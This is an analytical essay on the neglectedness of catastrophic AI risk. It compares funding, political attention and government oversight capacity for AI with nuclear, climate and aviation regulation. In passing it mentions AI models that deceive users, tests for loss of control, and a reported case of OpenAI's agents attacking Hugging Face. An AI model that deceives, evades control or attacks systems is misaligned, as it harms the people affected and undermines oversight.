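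The number of bills is even less informative, since members can easily introduce a bill and most bills never become law. A count of AI bills would also include successful ones that have little to do with catastrophe. The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes. The House's vote on remote access to AI chips was mostly about China. By contrast, a bill that Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 was mainly about catastrophic risk. It would make developers submit their most advanced systems to federal tests for dangers such as loss of control.

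The purpose of an open letter is clearer, but signing one takes even less effort. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. More than 100,000 people signed. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 30% of Americans said companies should stop developing powerful AI systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted companies to slow down. President Trump opposed a slowdown because he feared China would gain an advantage.

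### Attention to other dangers

Most measures of attention to AI overstate attention to catastrophic risk and should be reduced by the share that goes to jobs, children, deepfakes and other problems. Polls suggest that this share is large even when the question is about serious harm. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52% said they worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% said they worried more about autonomous AI agents. Misuse can be catastrophic, but some people who chose it may have been thinking of fraud or surveillance.

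Concern about jobs competes strongly with catastrophic AI risk for political attention. In AP-NORC's poll, about as many people wanted the government to protect workers as wanted it to keep AI under human control. A truck driver from Minnesota told Ortutay and Sanders that losing his job was his main worry about AI. The share of U.S. workers who fear that technology could make their jobs obsolete rose seven points in a year to 27% (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*).

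Schumer's forums give a rough idea of how much to discount total political attention to AI. Only one of the nine was mainly about long-term risks and "doomsday scenarios", while others covered subjects such as the workforce, elections and copyright. If a ninth of all political attention to AI went to catastrophic risk, counting only that ninth instead of the total would raise the score by 1.9 points on 80,000 Hours' neglectedness scale.

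Some attention to other problems still helps. A law that makes companies report serious incidents could reveal a model that deceives its users, even if legislators passed the law to protect children. This is indirect effort, like academic research on reliability. But attention to other problems could also crowd out work on catastrophe, if legislators feel they have dealt with AI once they have passed a law on deepfakes.

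### Scoring active supporters

80,000 Hours' scale has a column for active supporters, so anyone scoring AI risk has to decide who counts as one. The table below applies four possible definitions, assuming 270 million US adults.

| Who counts as an active supporter | Number of people | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Americans concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 197 million | 1.4 |
| Americans very concerned about this | 103 million | 2.0 |
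| Americans who name technology as a most important problem | 2.7 million | 5.1 |
| People who signed the 2025 statement on superintelligence | over 100,000 | about 8 |

The scale equates 1,000 supporters with one full-time worker, so each supporter should contribute about two hours of work a year. Counting everyone who is concerned would give the equivalent of 197,000 full-time staff, compared with the 489 non-technical staff in McAleese's table. That is clearly too high, because answering a pollster's question takes less than a minute and changes very little. Counting only people who name technology unprompted would give 2,700, which is still generous, since many of them probably do nothing about it and some may mean a technology other than AI.

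The lowest column sets the score, so counting everyone concerned about AI risk as a supporter would lower its score from 3.8, based on money, to 1.4. Under either of the two stricter definitions, money is still the lowest column and the score stays at 3.8. The best definition would probably cover people who regularly donate, volunteer or contact their representatives because of AI risk. Membership lists and records of calls to Congress would be better evidence of how many such people there are than another opinion poll.

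### Whether attention replaces experts or makes them more useful

On 80,000 Hours' scale, a problem with more supporters always counts as less neglected. For someone deciding whether to work in governance, this is right only if attention can substitute for staff and money.

Political attention can sometimes replace work that people in the field would otherwise do. For example, when a congressional aide drafts a safety bill, a think tank no longer has to. Suppose 500 people work on governance, and political attention leads aides, journalists and officials to do as much of the same work as another 500 would. That attention then counts like any other indirect effort. Under the 1/R rule, it reduces the value added by the next person to join from k/500 to k/1,000. This halves the value of joining and makes governance 0.6 points less neglected.

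In other cases attention makes experts more useful. Suppose Congress has a 5% chance of passing a law on dangerous AI systems next year, and any law it passes has a 50% chance of working. If one more expert improved the drafting enough to raise that 50% to 52%, the chance of getting a law that works would rise by 5% × 2 percentage points, or 0.1 points. If political attention raises the chance of passing a law to 40%, the same expert adds 0.8 points, eight times as much. More attention would also attract more experts, but under the 1/R rule the number of experts would have to grow eightfold before one more added only 0.1 points again.

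In a middle case, the next worker adds the same amount however much attention there is. This happens if attention and staff combine the way funding and talent do in the square-root model.

Which case applies depends on the job. Attention replaces people who try to make the public worry about AI, since nearly three quarters of Americans already do. Many more people are still needed who can turn that worry into votes and calls to legislators, because few voters treat AI as a priority. Experts who can write workable rules gain the most from extra attention, as in the second example, because legislators have little use for their advice until they intend to act.

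That example also shows when campaigning is worth more than expertise. If Congress has a 5% chance of passing a law, a campaigner who raises this to 6% adds 0.5 percentage points to the chance of getting a law that works, five times as much as the expert adds. If the chance is 40%, raising it by one point still adds 0.5 points, but the expert adds 0.8. Few legislators seem worried about catastrophe, so Congress may well be closer to the first situation. The comparison assumes that one campaigner could raise the chance of passage by a whole percentage point, which is a lot to expect.

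Attention can also provoke opposition. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a new political group with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. Safety campaigns may need to grow just to keep the chance of passing a law from falling.

Measures of total political attention may overstate its usefulness when most of it comes from one side. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity in 2023. By 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44%. If legislators follow their voters, an AI safety bill could attract more supporters in Congress and still become harder to pass when it needs votes from both parties. An adviser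 whom Republican legislators trust might then be more useful than several who are well connected among Democrats.

Experts also have to be ready before attention arrives. Baumgartner and Jones found that attention comes in bursts, so someone who starts a law degree during one may graduate after it ends. If attention follows Downs's cycle, that person might still work at an agency that the burst created, where public interest matters less from day to day.

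## Compared with what

About 1,100 people worked in AI safety by McAleese's 2025 count, and funders expected to commit nearly $2 billion to the field in 2026. Whether either number is small or large depends on the reference pool, the quantity it is compared with. Almost any pool can make a cause look underfunded. *Everything is neglected* points out that Americans spend $15 billion a year on ice cream, about 12 times what philanthropists probably spent on AI safety in 2026, but that comparison doesn't help a donor work out what another dollar would do.

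People who discuss AI risk mostly use four pools, which answer different questions.

| Reference pool | Question it answers | Does it bear on marginal value? |
|---|---|---|
| Other causes, such as climate change, pandemics or nuclear weapons | Which cause should a donor choose? | Yes, if the donor might really give to either and can compare their importance and tractability |
| Spending on building AI | Is safety work keeping up? | Only if safety work is in something like a race, or if the pool predicts returns |
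| An ideal level of spending | Does the world spend too little overall? | Yes, if the ideal comes from expected damage and likely returns |
| The other branch of AI safety | Which job or grant within the field is better? | Yes, on the same conditions as for other causes |

Regulators of other dangerous industries make a fifth pool, useful mainly for judging government capacity.

### Why a small ratio can mislead

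Under the 1/R rule, the next dollar solves a fraction k/R of the problem, regardless of the size of any neighbouring industry. 80,000 Hours also leaves such industries out of its neglectedness score.

The ratio between two fields is still useful to someone choosing between them, but donors aren't choosing between safety research and chip factories, so the ratio between those two is less useful to them.

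A hypothetical case shows how far a ratio can mislead. People spend $500 billion a year on smartphones, battery fires cause $20 million of damage a year, and manufacturers spend $5 million a year on preventing them. Prevention therefore gets 0.001% of what phones get. If L is the yearly damage from the whole problem, the next dollar prevents

k × L ÷ R

dollars of damage. If doubling the spending would solve 10% of the problem, k is 0.144 and the next dollar prevents 58 cents of damage. Manufacturers are already spending too much on prevention, even though they spend almost nothing compared with the price of the phones.

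### When safety is in a race

Spending on building AI is the pool that fundraisers mention most. The comparison matters if the outcome depends on how safety work compares with capability work, rather than on how much safety work people do. Write S for safety spending and C for spending on capabilities, and suppose the share of the problem solved depends on the logarithm of their ratio:

k·ln(S/C) = k·ln S − k·ln C

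More spending on capabilities makes the world less safe, but the next safety dollar still adds k/S, as it would without a race.

In a different kind of race, the chance of a good outcome is S/(S + C), where S is safety spending and C is capability spending. The next safety dollar then adds C/(S + C)² to that chance, which is close to 1/C when safety spending is much smaller than capability spending. In that case, a tenfold increase in capability spending cuts the effect of the next safety dollar to about a tenth. In this race, a huge gap between the two is a reason for alarm, but also a reason to expect less from a donation. Growth in capability spending makes the next safety dollar more valuable only while safety spending is the larger of the two.

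*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company over the 18 months in which its systems go from automating programming to outperforming top experts. The company starts with 50% of its computing power on capability research, 5% on safety research and 45% on serving customers. In the model, the growth rate of safety knowledge depends on safety research's share of computing power, so doubling the total without changing the shares has no effect on it. Raising safety's share from 5% to 10% increases the rate by about a fifth.

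Taking computing from capability research also slows that research. If the company halves the share for capability research, it reaches the end point about four months later, so safety researchers have longer to prepare for each new capability. At the allocation Gan examines, moving computing from capability research to safety reduces the danger by 25% more than moving the same amount from customers, even though the slower company also spends longer with dangerous systems at each level.

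A company can get that extra benefit, as can a regulator who can tell it how to divide its computing, but a donor who pays for another safety researcher adds to safety work without taking anything from capabilities work. Gan also assumes, without demonstrating it, that safety's share is what matters. This seems reasonable for tests that researchers must repeat on every new model, but less so for a mathematical result that applies to models of any size.

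Even without a race, the amount spent on building AI can help predict the returns to safety work. If that spending brings the danger closer, each person-year of safety work counts for more, as in the deadline models. But some of the spending is also indirect effort on safety. A donor needs an estimate of these effects, which the ratio alone doesn't provide.

### Climate change and nuclear weapons

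Comparisons with other causes depend heavily on which funders are counted. Longview's *Nuclear Weapons Policy* puts philanthropic funding for reducing nuclear risk at about $45 million a year worldwide, with less than half going to the work most relevant to catastrophe. The MacArthur Foundation, then the field's largest funder, left in 2020. ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* estimates that foundations and individuals gave $11.7–18.4 billion to limit climate change in 2024, or about 2.1% of all philanthropy.

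Including spending by governments and companies changes the comparison. 80,000 Hours has guessed that total spending on nuclear security is between $1 billion and $10 billion a year. *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2026* (Abraham, de Aragão Fernandes et al., 2026) estimates that total climate finance passed $2 trillion in 2024 and reached about $2.06 trillion in 2025. The 2024 total includes $572 billion from commercial financial institutions and $333 billion from households, for purchases such as electric cars and heat pumps.

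Many of those households wanted a car and would not say they were working on climate change, so much of the $2 trillion is indirect effort on 80,000 Hours' definition. A comparable total for AI safety would include everything companies spend to make their products more reliable. India's *Methodological Considerations on the Climate Policy Initiative's Global Landscape of Climate Finance* calls for a closer look at the scope and methods behind the $2 trillion figure before a United Nations committee relies on it.

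Another possible pool is the money spent on the danger itself. *Premeditated* (2026), by ICAN, a campaign to abolish nuclear weapons, reports that the nine nuclear-armed states spent $119 billion on their arsenals in 2025, 19% more than the year before. For AI, 80,000 Hours describes the spending as hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and the table below uses $500 billion as a round figure. It adds the rough estimate of $220–750 million for company safety staff to the $1.2 billion from philanthropists.

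| What is compared | Nuclear weapons | AI safety | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropic spending a year | $45 million | $1.2 billion | $12–18 billion |
| All spending on the problem a year | $1–10 billion | $1.4–2 billion | $2,060 billion |
| Spending on the problem as a share of spending on the danger | 1–8% | 0.3–0.4% | about 200% |

The climate figure in the last row is the ratio of investment in clean energy to investment in fossil fuels, which Abraham and colleagues put at about two to one.

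Of nuclear risk, AI safety and climate change, nuclear risk is clearly the most neglected by philanthropy, with AI safety getting about 27 times as much. When government and company spending is included, AI safety may well be more neglected than nuclear risk. AI safety is also the most neglected of the three relative to spending on what creates the danger. Climate change is the least neglected by every measure. It gets about 10 times as much philanthropic money as AI safety, and more than 1,000 times as much when all finance is counted.

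For a donor choosing between nuclear risk and AI safety, the correct row depends on whether government money can replace theirs. A government can pay to secure nuclear material, but it is unlikely to fund independent critics of its own nuclear strategy, so the $45 million is the relevant figure for a donor interested in such critics. If the two problems were equally important and tractable, the 1/R rule would imply that the next dollar for nuclear risk does 27 times as much good as the next dollar for AI safety. Using the totals for all spending, it would do from about twice as much to a seventh as much.

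Grant applications give more direct evidence that good opportunities remain. Longview's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* reports that a first call for proposals drew nearly 500 applications, and that funders awarded $5.4 million out of more than $68 million in promising proposals. Unlike a ratio to military budgets, this shows that people had projects ready and lacked the money for them, though the funders may have called the rejected projects promising only because they deserved a closer look.

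### Compared with an ideal level

*Everything is neglected* objects that almost every cause gets less than it ideally should. Malaria is neglected in this sense, because nobody should die for lack of a $3 bed net. Charitable giving has stayed at around 2% of income for decades, according to the post, so a charity that raises a dollar usually takes it from another charity. Knowing that both charities are short of money doesn't help anyone choose between them.

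The post's example of such a claim is that stopping climate change would cost $9.2 trillion a year and "we are only spending $15 billion". This comparison is misleading because the two figures cover different pools of money. Philanthropists give about $15 billion, whereas the trillions are needed from investors of every kind. Abraham and colleagues compare need and spending within the same pool. They estimate that the world needs at least $6.2 trillion a year by 2035, and it already spends about a third of that minimum.

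A better-founded ideal can answer the objection. With logarithmic returns, the next dollar prevents k × L ÷ R dollars of damage, so spending (R) should rise until it equals k × L. Dividing this ideal level by current spending gives the return on the next dollar. A cause at a fortieth of its ideal level returns $40 of benefit per dollar and one at half its ideal level returns $2, so a donor can tell which is the better choice even though both are underfunded. But calculating the ideal requires estimates of importance and tractability, which makes it a full cost-effectiveness estimate.

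Suppose AI poses a 1% risk of human extinction over ten years, and value each life at $10 million, a standard figure for American government agencies. The expected loss for the 340 million Americans alone is $34 trillion, or $3.4 trillion a year. The ideal level of spending then depends on how much of the problem doubling the resources would solve.

| Share of the problem a doubling would solve | Ideal spending a year | Benefit of the next dollar at $1.2 billion a year |
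|---|---|---|
| 1% | $49 billion | $41 |
| 0.1% | $4.9 billion | $4.10 |
| 0.01% | $0.49 billion | $0.41 |

On these assumptions, the world spends too little on AI safety if doubling that spending would solve more than about 0.025% of the problem. 80,000 Hours' table for solvability goes no lower than 0.01%, so current spending would be too high only if the field were close to the bottom of that scale. Counting people outside the United States would strengthen the case for more spending, while a risk of 0.1% would cut every figure in the table by a factor of ten. Anyone who accepts a risk of around 1% can therefore be fairly confident that the world spends too little, though the shortfall could be anything from small to enormous.

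### Jones's estimate

The best-known estimate of ideal spending is in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. He also starts with a 1% risk over ten years and a value of $10 million per life, and gives no weight to future generations. He assumes that spending could remove at most half of the risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. In his model, the optimal amount is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

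Jones then ran the model 10 million times with a range of assumptions. Recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65% of runs and zero in 33%, mostly where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. Impatient_Longtermist (2025) used these results in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* to argue that the field gets less than a thousandth of the funding it should.

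But the main result doesn't seem to fit Jones's assumptions. American GDP is about $85,000 per person, so 15.8% of it for ten years comes to about $134,000 each. In return, each person's chance of dying falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. Jones appears to count the benefit of ten years of spending but the cost of only one.

A result from information security also suggests the figure is too high. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains, Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions, the best amount to spend on protection is at most about 37% of the expected loss. A 1% chance of losing a life worth $10 million is an expected loss of $100,000, so the limit would be about $37,000 per person.

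If the model counts the spending in all ten years and nothing else changes, the best amount to spend on a 1% risk is zero. Spending is worthwhile only above a risk of about 2.4%. The optimum is 8.3% of GDP a year for a 5% risk and 15.8%, Jones's original figure, for a 10% risk. These higher risks aren't outlandish, since Jones cites a survey in which AI researchers' median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

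Under the corrected model, ideal spending on a 1% risk is zero, while with logarithmic returns it can be $49 billion a year. The difference comes from assumptions about what the first few billion dollars achieve. In Jones's model, the first $1 billion removes only about 0.001% of the total risk. With logarithmic returns, if doubling spending solves 1% of the problem, adding $1 billion to today's $1.2 billion removes about 0.9%. Jones chose his figure for effectiveness as a plausible value and varied it widely, so his paper is not evidence that early spending achieves so little. Evidence about what safety spending has achieved so far would improve the estimate of ideal spending more than another estimate of the value of a life would.

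Other economic arguments leave out effectiveness altogether. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Growiec and Prettner calculate that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance of extinction 50 years later. They conclude that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal". But their figure is the most that complete safety would be worth, and complete safety may not be available at any price. If a safety project doesn't reduce the risk, society should spend nothing on it, however much it would pay to be completely safe.

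Some AI researchers propose an ideal level of safety spending without deriving it from estimates of damage. Gan cites a 2024 call by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues to spend at least a third of AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use, and reports that safety received about 6% of Anthropic's research computing in one week of 2026. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest a gap of roughly a factor of five, compared with the factor of a thousand that Impatient_Longtermist drew from Jones. Companies and regulators may find it easier to agree on a target of one third than on a calculation about the value of lives, but a donor can't use that target to work out how much good the next dollar would do.

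## Government capacity beside that of other hazardous industries

The European Union gained the power to enforce its rules on advanced AI models in August 2026, and the unit that evaluates those models had 36 people at the time. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has about 2,800 people, who oversee 94 power reactors and many smaller users of radioactive material. AI oversight looks badly understaffed when we compare total staff, but comparing officials per regulated site can lead to a different conclusion, because the world has only a handful of leading AI developers.

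### The AI bodies

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests advanced models and researches their dangers. It has more than 100 technical staff, at least twice the number in McAleese's table, as well as policy, operations and strategy teams. Its job advertisement *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* describes it as the largest and best-funded team in the world working to understand advanced AI risks. The institute is a research organisation, not a regulator, so it relies on developers to let it test their models.

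Over three years, its American counterpart has gone from being the AI Safety Institute to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in June 2025, and now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, which implies a British budget of around $80 million.

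Other sources give slightly different figures for CAISSI. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists a base of $11 million and a proposed increase of $16 million. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts current funding at about $15 million, because it includes half of a $10 million loan, covering two years, from a government technology fund.

NIST's budget doesn't give a headcount for the centre, but it allows a rough estimate. The extra $16 million would pay for 34 positions and their running costs, or about $470,000 each. At that rate, a budget of $11 million supports 23 people. IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 including overheads, which means $15 million supports 43. The calculations below use a headcount of 30. The centre's actual headcount cannot be much higher than 90, because all of NIST's work on AI had 93 positions in 2026.

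NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out a remit of voluntary agreements, voluntary standards and unclassified tests. CAISSI cannot compel companies to do anything. Its tests focus on "demonstrable risks", and the listed examples are cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, but not loss of control. Staff also assess foreign AI systems and follow international competition, so only some of the roughly 30 employees work on catastrophic risk.

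The centre's director lost the job in April 2026, within days of starting, and the next one resigned after a few months. In June Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House about reports that the centre had been told to stop publishing its evaluations of advanced models (Budd (2026)), and by November it had stopped publishing them. Yet in its budget request NIST measures the centre's performance by its published reports, promising eight in 2027 with the extra money and four without it.

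In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). If the centre has about 30 staff, that is about a tenth of them. President Trump has also set up a Super Intelligence Force with four leaders, but it has no statutory authority (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). Some people told ABC News that closer ties to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. Critics worried that the White House might alter or suppress its findings to please the industry.

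The European AI Office has far more legal power. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand technical documents and access to models, evaluate the models, fine companies, and order them to fix problems, as Gao (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. It can also make a company withdraw a model from the market. The rules cover "systemic risks", which include loss of control and chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, according to *EU unveils global AI watchdog team as landmark AI Act takes effect* (2026).

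The EU AI Office had about 125 staff in 2025, but many of them promoted AI or dealt with other parts of the law, such as labels on AI-generated images. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. At IFP's rate of $350,000 per person, the unit would cost about $13 million a year. It was quick to send developers its first formal requests for information, on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

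### Beside the older regulators

The table compares these bodies with the NRC, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the safety branch of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The figures for these four are rounded, date from about 2025, and in some cases may be wrong by 10–20%, so small differences mean little. The NRC may also have shrunk since then, because in May 2025 President Trump ordered it to reorganise.

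| Body | Staff | Staff on catastrophic risk | Budget a year | Main powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Over 100 technical, plus others | Most | About $80M | None over developers |
| CAISSI | About 30 (estimate) | Some | $10–15M | None over developers |
| European AI Office | About 125 | Up to 36 | About $13M for the 36 (estimate) | Demand access, order changes, fine, withdraw models |
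| NRC | 2,800 | Most | $950M | License, inspect, shut down, fine |
| ONR | 700 | Most | $140M | License, inspect, stop work, prosecute |
| FAA safety branch | 7,500 | Few or none | $1,800M | Certify, inspect, ground aircraft, fine |
| IAEA | 2,500 | About 900, on safeguards | $500M | Inspect under treaties, report violations |

A reactor accident can force a whole region to evacuate but would not end civilisation, and the worst plane crashes kill hundreds of people. The FAA still has about 45 times as many safety staff as the three AI bodies combined (100 technical staff at the British institute, 30 at the American centre and 36 at the European unit). This suggests that governments don't base the number of officials they hire on the size of the worst possible accident.

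### The choice of divisor

There are many more reactors than AI developers, and AI has about as many government staff per developer as nuclear power has per reactor. The NRC has about 30 staff per reactor. The three AI bodies have about 33 for each of the five American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) that develop most of the leading models outside China. The ratios are also similar in Britain, where ONR has about 700 staff for some 35 licensed sites, or 20 per site, and the AI Security Institute has at least 20 technical staff per developer.

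The result is very different when measured by revenue. American reactors generate about 780 million megawatt-hours a year, worth about $31 billion at a wholesale price of $40 per megawatt-hour. OpenAI has annualised revenue of about $50 billion. The table uses only OpenAI's revenue for the whole AI industry, so it makes AI regulators look better funded relative to industry revenue than they are.

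| Regulator | Staff per reactor or AI developer | Budget per $1,000 of industry revenue |
|---|---|---|
| NRC | 30 | $31 |
| Three AI bodies together | 33 | $2.10 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 20 | $1.60 |
| European evaluation unit | 7 | $0.26 |
| CAISSI | 6 | $0.20 |

The three AI bodies have about as many staff per developer as the NRC has per reactor, but only a fifteenth as much funding per dollar of industry revenue. The American centre alone has about 1/150 as much funding per dollar of revenue as the NRC.

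Staff per reactor isn't quite comparable with staff per AI company, either, because about 20 companies operate the 94 reactors. The NRC has around 140 staff per company, four times as many as the AI bodies have per company. Adding the three AI bodies together may also overstate their capacity, because they may all test the same model. The last row shows the capacity of the US government alone.

Each divisor suits a different task. Staff per site is useful for inspections, because someone has to visit each site. But a reactor runs for decades on much the same design, while AI developers release new models every few months, so evaluators could feel short of staff even if the number of companies stayed the same. If the five companies each released four important models a year, the three AI bodies would have about eight people per model, and the American centre could report on only a fifth of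 the models at the rate NIST expects if funding does not increase.

Revenue shows how much regulation an industry could afford. The NRC recovers most of its budget in fees from the companies it regulates. If AI developers paid the same share of their revenue as nuclear operators, OpenAI would owe about $1.5 billion a year, nearly 15 times the combined budgets of the three AI bodies. But revenue is a poor measure of danger. If the price of electricity doubled, the NRC's budget would appear half as large relative to the industry's revenue, though the reactors would be no more dangerous.

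IFP instead divides by total government spending. It calculates that the US would spend $850 million a year if it spent the same share of its budget on AI evaluation as the UK does. This looks too high. US federal spending is roughly four times UK government spending, so if the UK spends $80 million, the US would need about $320 million to match its share. That is still more than 30 times what Congress gave CAISI in 2026.

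Dividing by expected damage would be better than any of these, since it would show where another official could prevent the most harm, but nobody knows the expected damage from AI to within a factor of ten. IFP avoids the need for a divisor by adding up the cost of the tasks the government has already given CAISI. It estimates that a minimal CAISI would cost $26 million a year and one able to do all the tasks would cost $84 million, so the $27 million in NIST's budget request would pay for roughly the minimal version. IFP based its estimate on interviews with evaluation organisations and staffing at similar institutions, including the British one, so the estimate partly assumes that the British institute is about the right size.

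### Regulators grow after accidents

One objection to this comparison is that it sets three-year-old organisations against mature ones. Congress created the FAA in 1958, after a 1956 collision between two airliners over the Grand Canyon killed 128 people. The NRC expanded after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. The IAEA gained stronger inspection methods in the 1990s, after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. AI has not yet had an accident on this scale, so a small regulator may be normal at this stage.

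This explains why the AI bodies are small, but it doesn't show that they are big enough. The older industries could learn from their accidents because most people survived them. People who worry about losing control of AI fear that the first serious accident could be too large to recover from. AI has also become a big industry while its regulators are still unusually new.

There are some signs of growth. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a congressional hearing in January that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop (2026)). The extra $16 million requested for the centre was the only increase in NIST's budget request, which would cut the agency as a whole by more than half. In June a House committee advanced a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorise funding for it (Roll Call (2026), *Federal AI security center measure advanced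 by House Science*). The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, had also drafted a broader bill on advanced AI with Lori Trahan, a Democrat (Obernolte and Trahan (2026), *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*).

None of this had reached the centre by November, when it still had $10 million a year. At the end of September, at least two of its teams were not hiring, according to its careers page (NIST (2026)). NIST's budget officers had by then raised the planned total to $28 million (Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*). The House's draft budget would give NIST's laboratories slightly less than the administration wanted, so the centre would probably have to compete with other NIST programmes for the increase.

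### Headcount without power

A large staff may achieve little if it can see only what companies choose to show it. Before 1991, IAEA inspectors in Iraq mostly visited sites the government had declared, and missed a weapons programme at undeclared ones. CAISI is in a similar position because it tests models under voluntary agreements. Access can also be slow. IFP reports that weeks after Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, the US agency responsible for protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks still couldn't use it.

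Legal powers aren't enough either. The FAA could have refused to certify the Boeing 737 MAX, but it left much of the checking to Boeing's own employees and approved the plane. Two of the planes later crashed, killing 346 people. According to Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, the EU learned from "a company blog post" in July 2026 that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Gao reports that Benifei urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

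The effects of staff and powers therefore multiply. Suppose a regulator has some chance of noticing that a model is dangerous and, if it notices, some chance of preventing the release. The percentages below are illustrations, not estimates for the British and European bodies.

| | Chance of noticing | Chance of preventing release | Overall chance | Gain from 10 points more chance of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
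| Many testers, no legal power | 40% | 10% | 4% | 1 point |
| Few testers, strong legal power | 20% | 50% | 10% | 5 points |

In this example, the smaller body prevents more dangerous releases, and extra testers would do five times as much good there. Ranking the two by headcount would put them in the wrong order. It would also favor hiring more people at the body without powers, when that body most needs a law giving it powers.

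The European unit comes closest to the second row, though 36 people can't watch every company closely. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) predicts that they will act selectively, mostly in response to complaints, and reports that eight think tanks have asked the European Commission to raise the number to 160 by 2030. Even a small team can deter a large company, however, because the AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, that is up to $1.5 billion, more than 100 times the estimated cost of the unit.

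Publishing test results gives an agency some influence even if it has no legal power, because customers and legislators can respond to a bad result. The US government crash-tests cars and publishes the results, which helps buyers compare them, and it also sets safety standards that manufacturers must meet. CAISI has always had less power than this because its standards are voluntary. It no longer publishes its results either, so its tests can influence only the developers and officials who see them privately.

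### Pay and borrowed staff

The NRC employs many people who know as much about reactors as anyone in the industry. An AI regulator has more trouble hiring comparable experts because AI companies pay so much more than the government. In its request, NIST offers AI research scientists $143,913 or $169,279 a year. IFP bases its estimate on a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale, and thinks senior researchers will need more. A safety researcher at a leading company may cost $600,000 to $2 million, enough to pay for two to six of IFP's government hires.

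Britain has done better at recruiting. The AI Security Institute's chief technology officer used to lead the governance team at OpenAI, and its research leaders came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Keeping such people may be harder. The institute's website lists Geoffrey Irving as chief scientist, but he also leads Resolution, an alignment research organisation that Coefficient Giving funds. Philanthropists who want stronger government testing can end up competing with governments for the few people able to do it.

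Comparing headcounts with those of nuclear regulators makes AI oversight look stronger than it is, because of low pay. If the best-qualified people go to companies, 33 officials per developer may do less than 30 per reactor. However, IFP expects evaluators to build many of their tests once and use them for years, so a regulator could hire engineers for a short period and then run the tests with fewer people.

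Governments can also assign existing staff to work on AI. NIST reports that a taskforce on testing AI for national security risks had drawn on more than 10 agencies by May 2026. A presidential order in June gave instructions on advanced AI to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency. Testing whether AI can help people make nuclear or biological weapons requires experts with security clearances, and the Department of Energy already employs them. If 10 agencies each provided the equivalent of two full-time staff, they would add 20 people to CAISI's 30 or so, but this would close less than 1% of the staffing gap with the NRC.

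Europe relies on existing agencies even more, because national authorities will enforce many of the rules on particular uses of AI. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which authority would act as their contact point, but only eight of the 27 had done so by March 2026. The EU has delayed the rules for high-risk uses until December 2027 and August 2028. These authorities will mostly deal with matters such as hiring software and medical devices, so the size of their staff would be a poor measure of capacity to address catastrophic risk.

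### Are regulators an input or part of the solution?

Government officials working on AI risk can be both a resource for reducing it and a sign of progress. They may do the same work as charity staff, such as reading a developer's safety report, so it seems natural to count both groups as resources. Many people in governance work are also trying to create a capable regulator, and if they succeed, hundreds of new officials will be evidence that the problem is closer to a solution.

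The two views imply different values for outside work. McAleese's table lists 404 non-technical FTE outside government, and the three AI bodies have about 166 staff on the narrow counts above. If each official does work that an outsider would otherwise have done, the 1/R rule applies to the combined total of 570, and the next outsider is worth 29% less than if officials were left out of the total.

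Suppose the European unit grows to 160 people, CAISI gets IFP's $84 million (enough for about 180 people at NIST's cost per position), and the British institute stays the same size. The three would then have about 440 staff. The next table shows the value of one more outside worker, on a scale where 100 is the value if officials neither replace nor help outsiders.

| What officials do for outside work | Value with 166 officials | Value with 440 officials |
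|---|---|---|
| Replace it one for one | 71 | 48 |
| Neither replace it nor help it | 100 | 100 |
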